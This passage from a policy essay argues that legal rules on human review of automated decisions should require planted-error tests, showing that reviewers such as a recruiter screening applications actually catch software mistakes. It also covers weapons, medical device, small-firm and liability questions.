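Patent law probably shouldn't change for the sake of oversight. If courts refused patents on software that nobody can check, anyone could use it, because using software doesn't require a patent. There are good reasons to reform the test, such as the disagreement between the courts and the Patent Office, but they have little to do with whether people can check the software.

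In weapons law, states could use the new talks in 2027 and 2028 to add measurable requirements. Officers who approve targets could be required to catch planted errors in exercises, such as a school that the software has labelled as a barracks, in the same time per target as in a real operation. An army that gives its officers twenty seconds per target would learn whether that is enough. For automatic guns, states could require a set number of realistic trials and fixed limits on area and duration. Applying planted-error tests to the Geneva text is an inference, and states might refuse to share the results for military reasons.

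No such test can cover proportionality, so a commander still has to make that judgment. The last redesign would forbid using a weapon to search a town for days if nobody could judge the likely harm to civilians in advance.

Data protection law exempts a decision from its rules on automated decisions if a person reviewed it beforehand, on the assumption that the reviewer would notice a mistake. The law should therefore require the organisation to prove that its reviewers catch mistakes, and treat the decision as automated if the organisation can't.

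People should keep the right to be heard after a decision even if the software is right 99.9 per cent of the time, because that right doesn't depend on accuracy. Sampling and certificates can't replace a conversation with someone who has the power to help. Better measurement can make that conversation more useful, because the reviewer will know what kinds of mistakes the software tends to make.

Product rules are the easiest place to start. The European standards that will support the AI Act could describe a planted-error test, in which people check a system's output after errors have been deliberately added. A provider would run the test on typical users before selling the system, and each deployer would run it on its own staff. In the United States, the FDA already recommends that makers of many medical devices test them with at least 15 people from each group of users. The agency could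 ask for a similar test before it treats software as exempt from the device rules. Doctors would read recommendations and the reasons for them, some of them wrong, and the maker would have to show that the doctors rejected enough of the wrong ones.

### A hiring process that passes today

This would make a difference in the case of the trained recruiter who read the engineer's application for two minutes and missed the software's mistake about her degree. The recruiter's review probably counts as a human decision in the EU, the UK and California.

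Under measured review, the company would first have to test the recruiter. It would give her 29 applications in which the software overlooked a valid degree, mixed with 162 that the software handled correctly. At two minutes each, this would take a little over six hours. If she caught only 12 of the 29 errors, her true detection rate would almost certainly be below 60 per cent, and she would fail. The engineer's rejection would then count as automated. In the EU, the company would need to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the engineer could have someone reconsider her case.

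The company could fix this by linking the software to an official list of recognised universities and showing the result on the recruiter's screen. If she then catches all 29 errors and leaves the 162 correct results unchanged, her review counts as a check for mistakes about degrees. The engineer would probably have reached the next round.

The test still wouldn't show whether the recruiter can correct the software's prediction of who would make a good planner, because the company doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed. The special rules should therefore still apply to a rejection based on that prediction, however carefully a recruiter has read the file. A complete ban seems unnecessary, since a wrongly rejected applicant can often apply again. But the applicant would still have the right to challenge the decision, even if the company added a person at the end of the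 process.

### Small firms and regulators

A six-hour test would make little sense for a firm that receives 40 applications a year, because reading them all at two minutes each takes only 80 minutes. Langer and colleagues warn that vague oversight rules are already a heavy burden on small businesses without a compliance department, and that some may give up on AI.

NASA also finds it expensive to test every inspector, so it publishes standard flaw sizes that it assumes most qualified inspectors can find. Engineers must design parts to survive any smaller flaw. An AI regulator could similarly publish cautious default detection rates for common tasks. A small firm could use the default rate without testing its reviewers, provided its system would be safe enough if they caught errors only at that rate. A firm that wanted to assume a higher rate would have to prove that its reviewers achieved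 it. Trade associations or software providers could also run shared tests for many small firms.

Regulators may lack the skills to design such tests, which need psychologists and statisticians as well as lawyers. But they don't have to run every test themselves. For the Pap smear test, American laboratories use programmes run by two professional associations that CMS has approved. A regulator that relies on outside testers has to supervise them, because a testing company paid by the firms it tests may attract more customers by making its tests easy.

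### Liability when a validated check fails

A validated check will sometimes fail, and validation gives a rough estimate of how often. The insurer that knows its error rate may be as high as 1 per cent has accepted that up to 120 of its 12,000 monthly decisions could be wrong. It saves money by not reviewing the rest, so it seems fair that it should compensate the people it wrongly refuses, even if it followed every rule. A reviewer who missed a mistake in good faith shouldn't have to pay. A testing company should be liable if it was careless, for instance if it used test errors that it knew were too easy to catch.

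Passing a test should therefore allow an organisation to use a system, but it should not protect the organisation from claims. American law on medical devices shows the danger of such protection. Since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), FDA approval of a high-risk device has blocked many lawsuits by patients the device injured. Utah's agreement with Nolla, by contrast, bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and injured patients keep the remedies that the agreement doesn't expressly waive.

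The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, and Bauer notes that nothing has replaced it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive on defective products, which covers software. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. In some cases, they will also be able to presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect too difficult to prove. But the directive covers harm such as injury and damage to property, so it wouldn't compensate the engineer for a lost job.

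Blycha and colleagues leave open whether whoever deploys an AI agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable even when not at fault. They warn that strict liability could discourage companies that can't manage or insure the risk from using agents. Measured error rates would help, because an insurer can price a 1 per cent risk more easily than an unknown one. If nobody can measure the rate, an insurer may refuse cover or charge a lot, which would discourage use of the agent even without a ban.
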